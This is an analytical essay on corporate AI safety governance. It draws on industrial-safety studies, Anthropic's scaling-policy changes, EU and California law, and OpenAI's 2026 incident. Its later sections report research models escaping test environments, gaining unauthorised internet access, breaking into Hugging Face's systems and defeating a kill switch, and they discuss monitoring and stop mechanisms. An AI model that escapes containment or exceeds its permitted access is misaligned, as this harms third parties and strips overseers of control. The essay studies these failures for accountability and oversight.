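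AI can support either decentralised or centralised decision-making. A model that explains an unusual test result to a night nurse gives her information she used to get from a specialist. The same model could read every note she writes and report any departure from policy to headquarters. Whether the hospital becomes more decentralised depends on which of these functions its managers buy and who may overrule the nurse.

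Recent studies show the first effect quite clearly. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour, less experienced agents improved the most, and customers were less likely to ask for a manager. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble a product-development task. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. With AI, technical and commercial staff also produced more similar proposals. AI seems to have supplied some of the knowledge they would otherwise have needed from another department.

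The software that employers install offers some evidence of the second effect. In a 2025 OECD survey of managers in six countries, most American and European firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate their staff. Much of this software is simpler than today's AI, and the survey cannot show that firms which adopt it take decisions away from their workers.

The customer-support study and the Procter & Gamble experiment did not track who could approve decisions before and after AI was introduced. Someone who can solve a problem alone may still need approval to act on the solution. The bank that Lanzolla and colleagues described in 2026 is a clearer example of authority moving down the hierarchy, because it gave its fraud analysts more power to close weak alerts, but it is only one case. Researchers could learn more by asking plant managers or ward staff the recession study's questions,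 such as how much they may spend without permission, before and after their employer adopts AI.

Decisions can also become more centralised without any change in who has the formal right to make them. The support agents were free to ignore the assistant, but it had learned mainly from the company's best performers and gave every agent similar advice. If thousands of employees follow one model, whoever updates it can change thousands of decisions at once. The employees will also tend to make the same mistakes.

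### Which uses of AI suit local decisions

Decentralisation helped in these studies when local staff knew something important that the centre did not, when they roughly shared the organisation's goals, and when someone could correct a mistake before it did much harm. The procurement officers knew their suppliers, and Buurtzorg's nurses know their patients. Organisations normally survive an overpriced purchase or a failed product, though either can be expensive.

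Much everyday use of AI meets these conditions. A support agent who rewrites a draft answer knows what the customer asked and can send a correction. A nurse who moves a patient up the triage list has seen the patient, and a doctor can reverse the change if someone checks soon. A benefits officer should be free to clear a claim that an AI system has flagged as suspicious. Stopping a payment needs more checks, because a family could lose its home before an appeal is heard.

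A product launch is a harder case because the team knows its customers and can usually withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, but may also be paid to launch on time. The team could reasonably choose the features and wording while someone with no bonus at stake approves the safety tests. Publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a weapon meets none of the three conditions.

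Permissions for AI agents fall in between, and a single setting can change who should decide. An engineer who lets an agent rewrite a copy of the company's software knows the task and can throw the copy away if it goes wrong. If the same engineer gives the agent access to live customer records, other teams and their customers bear the risk, and a backup cannot undo a leak. The company could let the engineer decide about the software copy and require a second team's approval for access to live records.

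## Whether internal safeguards survive competition and profit pressure

A rule that a second team must approve an AI agent's access to live records protects customers only while the company keeps it. A rival's product launch or a disappointing quarter gives managers a reason to relax it. Sceptics expect companies to give in to production pressure eventually. Studies of other industries are more mixed, and the outcome seems to depend heavily on whether the company itself bears the losses when something goes wrong.

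### Reactors in a competitive market

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American electricity markets opened to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent producers. A utility with regulated prices could recover its costs from customers, but the new owners earned only the market price. Some policymakers feared that these owners would skimp on safety.

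Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that utilities kept. A national trend, such as stricter regulation, should have affected both groups. After the sales, the sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, their workers received less radiation, and they generated more electricity.

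Hausman thinks that the new owners took more care because a shutdown cost them more. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, each day it is shut down costs the owner $480,000. A regulated utility could recover some of that loss through its prices, so it had less reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns.

The improvement may have been smaller than it first appeared. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) reanalysed emergency shutdowns, one of Hausman's measures, after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The estimated effect shrank, and it was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) published a reply. Neither analysis found that competition made the reactors less safe, although serious events are so rare that a small deterioration would be hard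 to detect.

Hausman's result also depended on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. Without one, the owner might have kept a faulty reactor running. Owners do not pay the full cost of a catastrophe, because the law limits their liability, and an owner about to close a plant has little reason to repair it. Like a reactor owner, an AI developer loses sales at once when its service goes down. But if its model helps a criminal attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the cost unless a court or regulator makes the developer pay.

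### Injuries near an earnings target

Investors can also create pressure to neglect safety. Stock-market analysts publish profit forecasts, and managers try hard not to miss them. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) matched those forecasts with official injury records from individual American workplaces, using 35,350 yearly observations from 868 firms between 2002 and 2011.

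In *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure*, Caskey and Ozel found that injury and illness rates were 5% to 15% higher when firms met or just beat their earnings forecasts than when they missed them or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or just beat their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others. In a company with 10,000 workers, that difference would mean about 46 more injuries a year.

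The firms that missed their forecasts are the most informative comparison. If bad management alone explained the injuries, these firms should have had at least as many as those that narrowly met their forecasts, but they had fewer. This pattern is consistent with managers meeting targets by making people work harder and spending less on areas such as maintenance and training, and Caskey and Ozel found signs of both. But this is a correlation, so the pressure to meet forecasts may not explain the whole difference.

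The link was weaker where injuries cost the firm more or workers had more power. Among firms that just met their forecasts, those in heavily unionised industries had injury rates about 6.4% lower than those in less unionised ones. Rates were nearly 5% lower in states with high workers' compensation premiums. Firms that did a lot of business with the government also had better safety records, probably because a poor record could cost them contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes putting similar pressure on AI developers by requiring audits before governments buy their products.

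Attention from analysts and investors may improve safety, even if a tight target harms it. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at firms that more analysts followed, and managers of those firms were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. An AI company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026, gets both the attention and the targets. Where another firm might skip maintenance, it might shorten a test or leave a safety post empty, and neither would appear in any injury record.

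### A voluntary code without penalties

Companies sometimes try to limit competitive pressure by agreeing to a common standard. The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. All members of the main trade association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

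The codes specified what procedures members should have but set no targets for the results. By using less office paper, a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled none of them for doing too little.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members polluted more than non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards.

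A stricter analysis, which controlled for fixed differences between firms, found no significant difference between members and non-members. There is therefore no sign in the data that membership helped, but the evidence that it did harm is weaker. Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully have advertised great progress under Responsible Care even if the programme had contributed nothing.

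Later research found that the programme had opposite effects on pollution and accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction depended on the method. One method gave 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%, and another gave 0.66 fewer, which would be about 15% from the same starting point.

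Companies may follow a voluntary code mainly where it saves them money, which would explain the difference. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. The studies did not test this interpretation directly, but it fits what Hausman found at nuclear plants. If it is right, a voluntary AI code is more likely to prevent service failures than harm to strangers.

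### Inspectors whom the company did not choose

From 2005, Responsible Care required outside certification. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. One possible reason is that a certifier is usually a contractor, with no power to fine a client or order repairs.

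Government inspectors have a better record. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which created a natural experiment. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and their cost fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%).

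The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims rather than the firms' own logs. Inspectors often find incomplete logs and make firms correct them, so using the logs could have made inspections appear to increase injuries. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that there was evidence the improvement lasted at least five years. About 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, so inspections did not seem to drive firms out of business.

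Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found a similar effect for random federal inspections, which reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. The agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors to the workplaces where they would prevent the most.

Random visits give much better evidence than the record of a voluntary scheme. Levine's testimony mentions a federal programme whose members have injury rates far below their industry's average. But firms must have a below-average rate to join and stay, so members would look safe even if the programme did nothing. Similarly, if companies that sign an AI code have fewer incidents, that may be because more careful companies were readier to sign.

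AI inspectors would have a harder job than California's. The Californian firms had only one site each, and an unguarded saw is easy to recognise as a hazard. Experts agree less about how to recognise a dangerous model. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving private auditors much of the work, but it also calls for an independent body, with government-approved standards, that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. That threat would discourage auditors from being too lenient with their clients.

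### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented case of an AI safeguard under competitive pressure is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company published in September 2023 as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Like an error budget, this commitment set the stopping point before anyone knew which project it would delay.

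Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's explanation that it had hoped the industry would reach agreement about risks, but this had not happened. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

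This argument has some merit, because a company that pauses does not stop its rivals and may lose both influence and the chance to study the most capable models. But a leading AI developer nearly always has a rival close behind, so an exception for competition could apply whenever a pause would be expensive. The argument also assumes that the company will remain more careful than its rivals after dropping a promise that helped make it more careful.

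The new policy added other obligations. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists published risk reports, external review of those reports, and a public roadmap of safety goals. TIME reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The roadmap lets outsiders check some promises. One goal was to build an internal system that could defeat Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, ahead of the 1 January 2027 target, but Anthropic judged this itself. A commitment to complete a research project also does not require the company to give anything up, as a commitment to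 stop work would.

### Criticism before the flotation and a delay after it

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark and some people who want AI to develop faster. The signatures show how much Anthropic's reputation has suffered among people who follow AI, but most signers have no inside knowledge of how the company makes decisions.

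Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks no company can solve the problem alone. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block dangerous training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A company that waited would not fall behind rivals bound by the same law. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain.

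Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic, too, said it would delay its next model while it strengthened safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said the delay could continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news.

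This delay is a counterexample to the claim that a listed company can never wait, but it is only one case, and it came when the company was facing unusually public criticism. The accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed. Johnson and Nolan describe a later release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) refers to training. If Anthropic delayed only the release, its staff and agents may still be using the model, and it could cause harm from inside the company.

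### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's IPO filing of 26 October 2026 gives public shareholders almost no control. According to Fortune's account of the filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share that they hold through a company.

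When a founder controls the votes, investors cannot vote out a board for delaying a launch. But they can still sell their shares, which lowers the value of employees' stock and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money for computing power.

The arrangement is also less useful if the founders themselves are in too much of a hurry. Shareholders who wanted more caution would have no more power than those who wanted less. The trust could appoint different directors, who could replace the chief executive, but that would take too long to stop a release planned for the following week. Someone inside the company needs the authority to halt such a release.

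The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and they can do so without losing their majority vote. The pledge weakens their financial reason to rush, but they would also lose less money if a disaster destroyed the company's value. Their control ends if the holding company has fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can change it by amending its rules. A safeguard in a company's constitution is harder to remove than one in a policy, but its strength depends on who can amend the constitution.

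### Whether revisions follow evidence or rivals

Barkett and colleagues predict that a company learning from experience will revise its safety policy after new safety evidence, and will qualify or strengthen the capability thresholds that trigger safeguards. A drifting company would revise its policy after competitive events, making its procedures more permissive and its exceptions for competition more firmly established.

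Anthropic is a convenient company to test, because Anthropic (2026) publishes its old versions and marked-up copies that show recent changes. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions. This table applies the test to the first four revisions:

| Date | Main change | Stated reason or nearby event | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Allowed six months between routine evaluations, up from three | Experience from the policy's first year | Unclear: a looser rule, but a plausible lesson |
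| 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for help with state weapons programmes and split the one for AI research | Clarifying when models need stronger safeguards | Learning |
| 14 May 2025 | Excluded some sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Eight days before the first release under that standard | Unclear: close to the company's own launch |
| 24 February 2026 | Dropped the unilateral pause; added risk reports and a roadmap | Rivals' behaviour and lack of agreement on risks | Drift on pausing, but more openness |

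The exception for competition became more prominent. The October 2024 version already said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. By February 2026 the policy had an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", and competition had become a main reason for dropping the pause. This is the clearest evidence in the record for the sceptics' view. The March 2025 revision is evidence against it, and the remaining two revisions could fit either explanation.

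Four more revisions followed between 2 April and 8 July 2026. Testing them properly would mean reading the marked-up copies line by line, preferably without knowing the dates, and deciding whether each change made the policy stricter or looser, then comparing the results with a list of events drawn up in advance.

Even then, dates alone would prove little, because competitive events are so common. Suppose Anthropic's rivals together release an important model every three weeks on average, at random intervals. A revision on any given day would have a 76% chance of coming within 30 days after a release, so about six of the eight revisions would do so by chance. A rival's new model can also be evidence about safety, if it shows that a dangerous ability has arrived sooner than expected.

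The company's explanations do not settle the matter either. Anthropic openly blamed competition in February 2026, but a less candid company could have made the same change and called it a technical improvement, and the test would then wrongly favour that company. Auditors with access to board papers could see which events executives were discussing when they decided on a revision. Comparing several companies would also help, because they would all have faced the same releases and much of the same public safety research.

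### What the law adds

Companies can't rewrite legal requirements the way they can their own policies. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

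That chapter covers organisation as well as technology. Under it, developers must decide who oversees serious risks, who manages them, who monitors that work and who provides independent assurance. This division of roles is close to the three lines of defence that Schuett recommended. Developers must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

The code also asks for a "healthy risk culture" and lists signs that a company could point to: leaders set an example, staff can challenge decisions, incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys show that staff are comfortable raising concerns. Leading AI companies have not published this kind of survey evidence. The signs are examples, not requirements, so a company could satisfy the regulator without running a survey.

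The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. The reports concern AI agents that escaped from tests, so it is unclear whether the Commission will examine the companies' risk culture. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

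California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, focuses on transparency and whistleblower protection. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies can still weaken their promises, but the published justifications will make Barkett and colleagues' test easier to apply to other developers. A breach can cost up to $1 million, which is a small sum for a leading AI company.

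The law protects employees who report a breach of the law itself or a catastrophic risk that poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and inform their directors and officers about reports at least every quarter, which makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning.

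Under California's SB 53, if an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices the same dangerous behaviour in a model as a safety evaluator may have to rely instead on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report violations of the law. SB 53's whistleblower provisions also do not cover warnings given to journalists.

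There is no public count yet of the people who have used these protections. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of whistleblowers' reports every year. As in Edmondson's hospital units, a small number of reports would not prove that there was little to report.

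## What OpenAI's 2026 security incident shows about its organisation

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People at OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier, so the incident is a rare example of how a leading AI developer handles bad news. Most of the record comes from OpenAI. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) traces nearly everything known about the incident to OpenAI's report, a report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, a blog post by Hugging Face and a conference talk by OpenAI staff. METR and Redwood did not assess how well OpenAI had investigated itself.

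### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI already had written rules about who decides on safety. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for new models. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. An engineer who sees a model misbehave during a test needs a different kind of rule, about whom to tell and who may stop the test. OpenAI also had a plan for responding to safety incidents, but it did not work well that summer.

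According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed unauthorised activity in late May, including internet access that the models were not supposed to have. Nguyen and colleagues, who assembled a timeline from the company's disclosures, report that nobody stopped the work. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Researchers traced it to an evaluation, and staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July another alert revealed a more serious breach of OpenAI's research systems. Staff made partial repairs and restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began three days later.

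The people leading the 5 July response did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. Booth reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, after going to the police without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first signs, and announced it the next day. OpenAI says it had begun stopping evaluation runs on 19 July. Nguyen and colleagues report that it did not shut down the research models until 23 July and found one version still running on 29 July.

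The July response resembles structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for a division of work that unintentionally hides a danger. One team had seen the signs, while other people were deciding whether it was safe to restart. OpenAI had made this worse by concentrating its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Its monitors did not cover every training run and evaluation in which models used tools.

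The comparison with NASA seems to fit OpenAI's decision of 27 June better than its response in July. The NASA engineers and project managers responsible for the boosters knew about the damaged O-rings but wrongly judged the damage acceptable. On 27 June, OpenAI staff similarly had an alert, found its source and decided to carry on. In July, the people leading the response seem to have lacked important facts. A better reporting channel would have helped then, but it might have changed nothing in June, when staff did receive the warning.

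Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI saw models escape in late May and let the evaluation run. OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals should have led to a faster response. These signals are easier to pick out in hindsight because models under test often behave oddly. It would help to know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had investigated that spring and rightly dismissed.

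### New rules on who must speak and who may stop

In August, OpenAI said it was introducing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it also set a default that responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A rule on when to escalate requires the people who first notice a problem to report certain signs to others, even if they think the signs are unimportant. This is useful because they may have only part of the evidence and so be badly placed to judge. Without such a rule, the team that saw the activity in May could keep the matter to itself if it thought the activity was unimportant.

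Naming the teams that must respond to an alert prevents any one of them from deciding alone what it means. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that a top-priority alert now goes to the safety, security and research teams together. A security engineer who finds a damaged server can ask a safety researcher what the models were doing at the time, and researchers who want to finish a run no longer judge the alert by themselves. But when three teams share a duty, each may wait for the others to act, so one person still has to be in charge.

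OpenAI did not say in either of its August posts who can stop or restart a run. This omission matters most for restarts, because the staff who resumed the evaluations on 7 July had already responded to one breach and lacked information that colleagues had. A restart rule could require approval from someone with no stake in finishing the evaluation, who would first have to ask other teams whether they had seen anything similar.

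The 30-minute default reverses the burden of proof that the shuttle's engineers faced before Challenger. Suppose that after half an hour the responders think there is a 10% chance that an alert is real. If they needed proof of danger before stopping, the run would continue, but under the new rule they pause it. If a pause costs $200,000, stopping is cheaper on average whenever a real breach would do more than $2 million of damage. OpenAI also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up suspicious activity, so if it meets both targets, a severe case should run for no more than about an hour.

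Whether the new rule would prevent a repeat depends on what counts as a false alarm. On 27 June the alert was accurate and staff knew which evaluation had caused it, but they didn't think it required a stop. Staff could make the same decision again if the rule lets them dismiss an alert because the activity is a known feature of an experiment, but if they have to show that the activity did not happen or was authorised, the run stops.

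The default also applies only to alerts from automated monitors, whereas people noticed the first signs in May. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI began introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. This process is closer to what the May team needed, provided staff believe they can use it safely.

### The pauses and their cost

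For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and safety work and kept its largest planned training run on hold beyond that period. The attack had taken its officials by surprise, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

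The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It did estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use, so a job that needs 1,000 chips to run the model would need about 200 more to monitor it. A safeguard that uses this much computing power is hard to dismiss as paperwork, but it is also an obvious thing to cut if someone wants to save money later.

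The attack was one reason for the pause. Another was OpenAI's early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework already required safeguards during the development of such a model, as well as before its release. OpenAI wrote that rule before it knew which project the rule would delay, and the rule may have contributed to the pause.

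Outsiders had no way to check what the pause involved. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes online commenters who suspected the pause was marketing or an excuse for a disappointing training run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. The same report mentions investors who were unhappy that OpenAI's revenue had grown by only 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion. That pressure gave OpenAI a good reason not to slow down, which makes a purely cosmetic pause less likely.

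On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the improvements made after July had proved insufficient. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) adds that the company's kill switch failed. But monitors caught the escape, and OpenAI says its second pause began the same day, whereas in the summer eight weeks passed between the first signs of the attack and its discovery. The second pause covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and lasted until 1 October.

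OpenAI then went further in shifting the burden of proof. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that other hazardous industries use, as an aspiration. That week OpenAI also shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Kroll and colleagues' worry about symbolic compliance suggests asking whether a bad result ever changes a decision, as it did in this case.

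### The safeguards of November 2026

By November, OpenAI had given software some of the authority to stop work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the arrangements, which OpenAI set out on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Monitors track all activity by the company's most capable research models. If one of these models reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically, so nobody has to decide first whether the alert justifies stopping.

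People still decide on other stops, and a separate system carries them out. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central tool that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also stops output if the tool itself fails. This design is sensible, given that staff found a version of a research model still running that summer, days after the shutdown began. But the 35 seconds start only once a person or program has decided to stop the model, and in May and June none did.

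A model and its safeguards must also pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The first review matters because a model can do harm without being released. The model that did most to drive the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research only. OpenAI doesn't claim that its test environments are inescapable, and it has teams of its own models try to break out of them.

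Employees can flag incidents for possible public disclosure, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. This lets staff challenge a manager who wants to keep an incident quiet, but the dispute is settled by OpenAI's own leaders, who have more to lose from an embarrassing announcement than an outside body would.

### A team reorganised and three people dismissed

The evidence on OpenAI's culture is more disputed than the evidence on its rules. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that its work went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for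 each kind of risk all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

Both sides accept that different people are responsible for different risks, so they disagree partly about what to call that arrangement. It matters more whether anyone can combine what the specialists know. Specialists may understand their own subjects better than a general team would, but they could miss a warning that concerns two subjects. On OpenAI's account, Jain would have to notice it, which is a lot to ask of one executive unless the specialists also share what they find with each other.

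In October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which raises a more direct question about whether staff can speak up. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives competing accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and later described a pattern of misconduct that broke its policies. It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

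Korbak said the company had told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it. All three denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press.

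In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They described the earlier culture warmly, saying that staff could disagree openly and were encouraged to consult outside experts. They noted that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the public petition for pacing AI development, which would be surprising if everyone there were frightened. They complained that conduct "considered normal last month" could now get someone fired.

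Outsiders cannot tell from this record whether the dismissals were fair. A developer has to protect its secrets, and employment rules may limit what it can reveal about individuals. The three former employees have a stake in their own account, and their report of fear among colleagues is second-hand. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the dismissals as proof that self-policing is dangerous, but Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so is not neutral either.

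Even fair dismissals can discourage reporting if staff cannot tell which conduct led to them. An engineer deciding whether to tell an auditor about a problem will think about what happened to the last person who worked closely with an auditor. OpenAI could reduce that fear, without discussing the three cases, by publishing what employees may tell outside assessors and who can approve exceptions. California's SB 53 would not solve this problem, because it does not cover reports to an outside auditor such as METR.

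The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI did not end the work. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot with METR and three other groups. The pilot includes discussions with employees, rules for settling disputes, and cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest. Once the assessors publish their findings, it will be easier to judge whether the access is narrower than before.

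### A resignation and a comparison with nuclear power

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned at about the same time. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that the stakes of its failures were growing with the technology's capabilities (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He called for layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that no single human mistake could lead to disaster (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

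Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working, and blamed a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". Vaughan similarly argued that conscientious people at NASA worked to a schedule that left too little time for ambiguous problems. The weak point in Robinson's argument is its appeal to backups, because Sagan's work on nuclear weapons gives reasons to doubt that adding more always helps, and an AI developer does not yet know its hazards as well as a reactor operator does. Aircraft carrier crews learned to land jets by trial and error, but that method becomes unacceptable when one error could harm many people outside the organisation. Robinson thinks AI is reaching that point.

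OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. This answers the request for more layers. OpenAI said little about the pace of launches, although it had just shelved one.

### Whether "rogue" agents explain the failure

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the incident the work of "rogue" or "misaligned" agents. People at OpenAI set the models' goals, loosened the usual safeguards for certain work, advised against stopping in June and approved the restart in July. If investigators start by asking why a model misbehaved, they may help the company present the attack as a new kind of event that nobody could have foreseen. Nguyen and colleagues would start with the decisions and duties of the people who ran the system,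 and treat the episode as a conventional failure of safeguards.

The objection is right about responsibility. A chemical company cannot excuse a leak by saying that the gas was unusually corrosive, and OpenAI knew it was testing its models' ability to break into systems. But the objection goes too far if it implies that the models' behaviour is irrelevant. OpenAI needs to know why its models acted as they did to train them differently, and the managers of a hazardous system need to understand the hazard. The company's account covers both the models' conduct and its own slow response.

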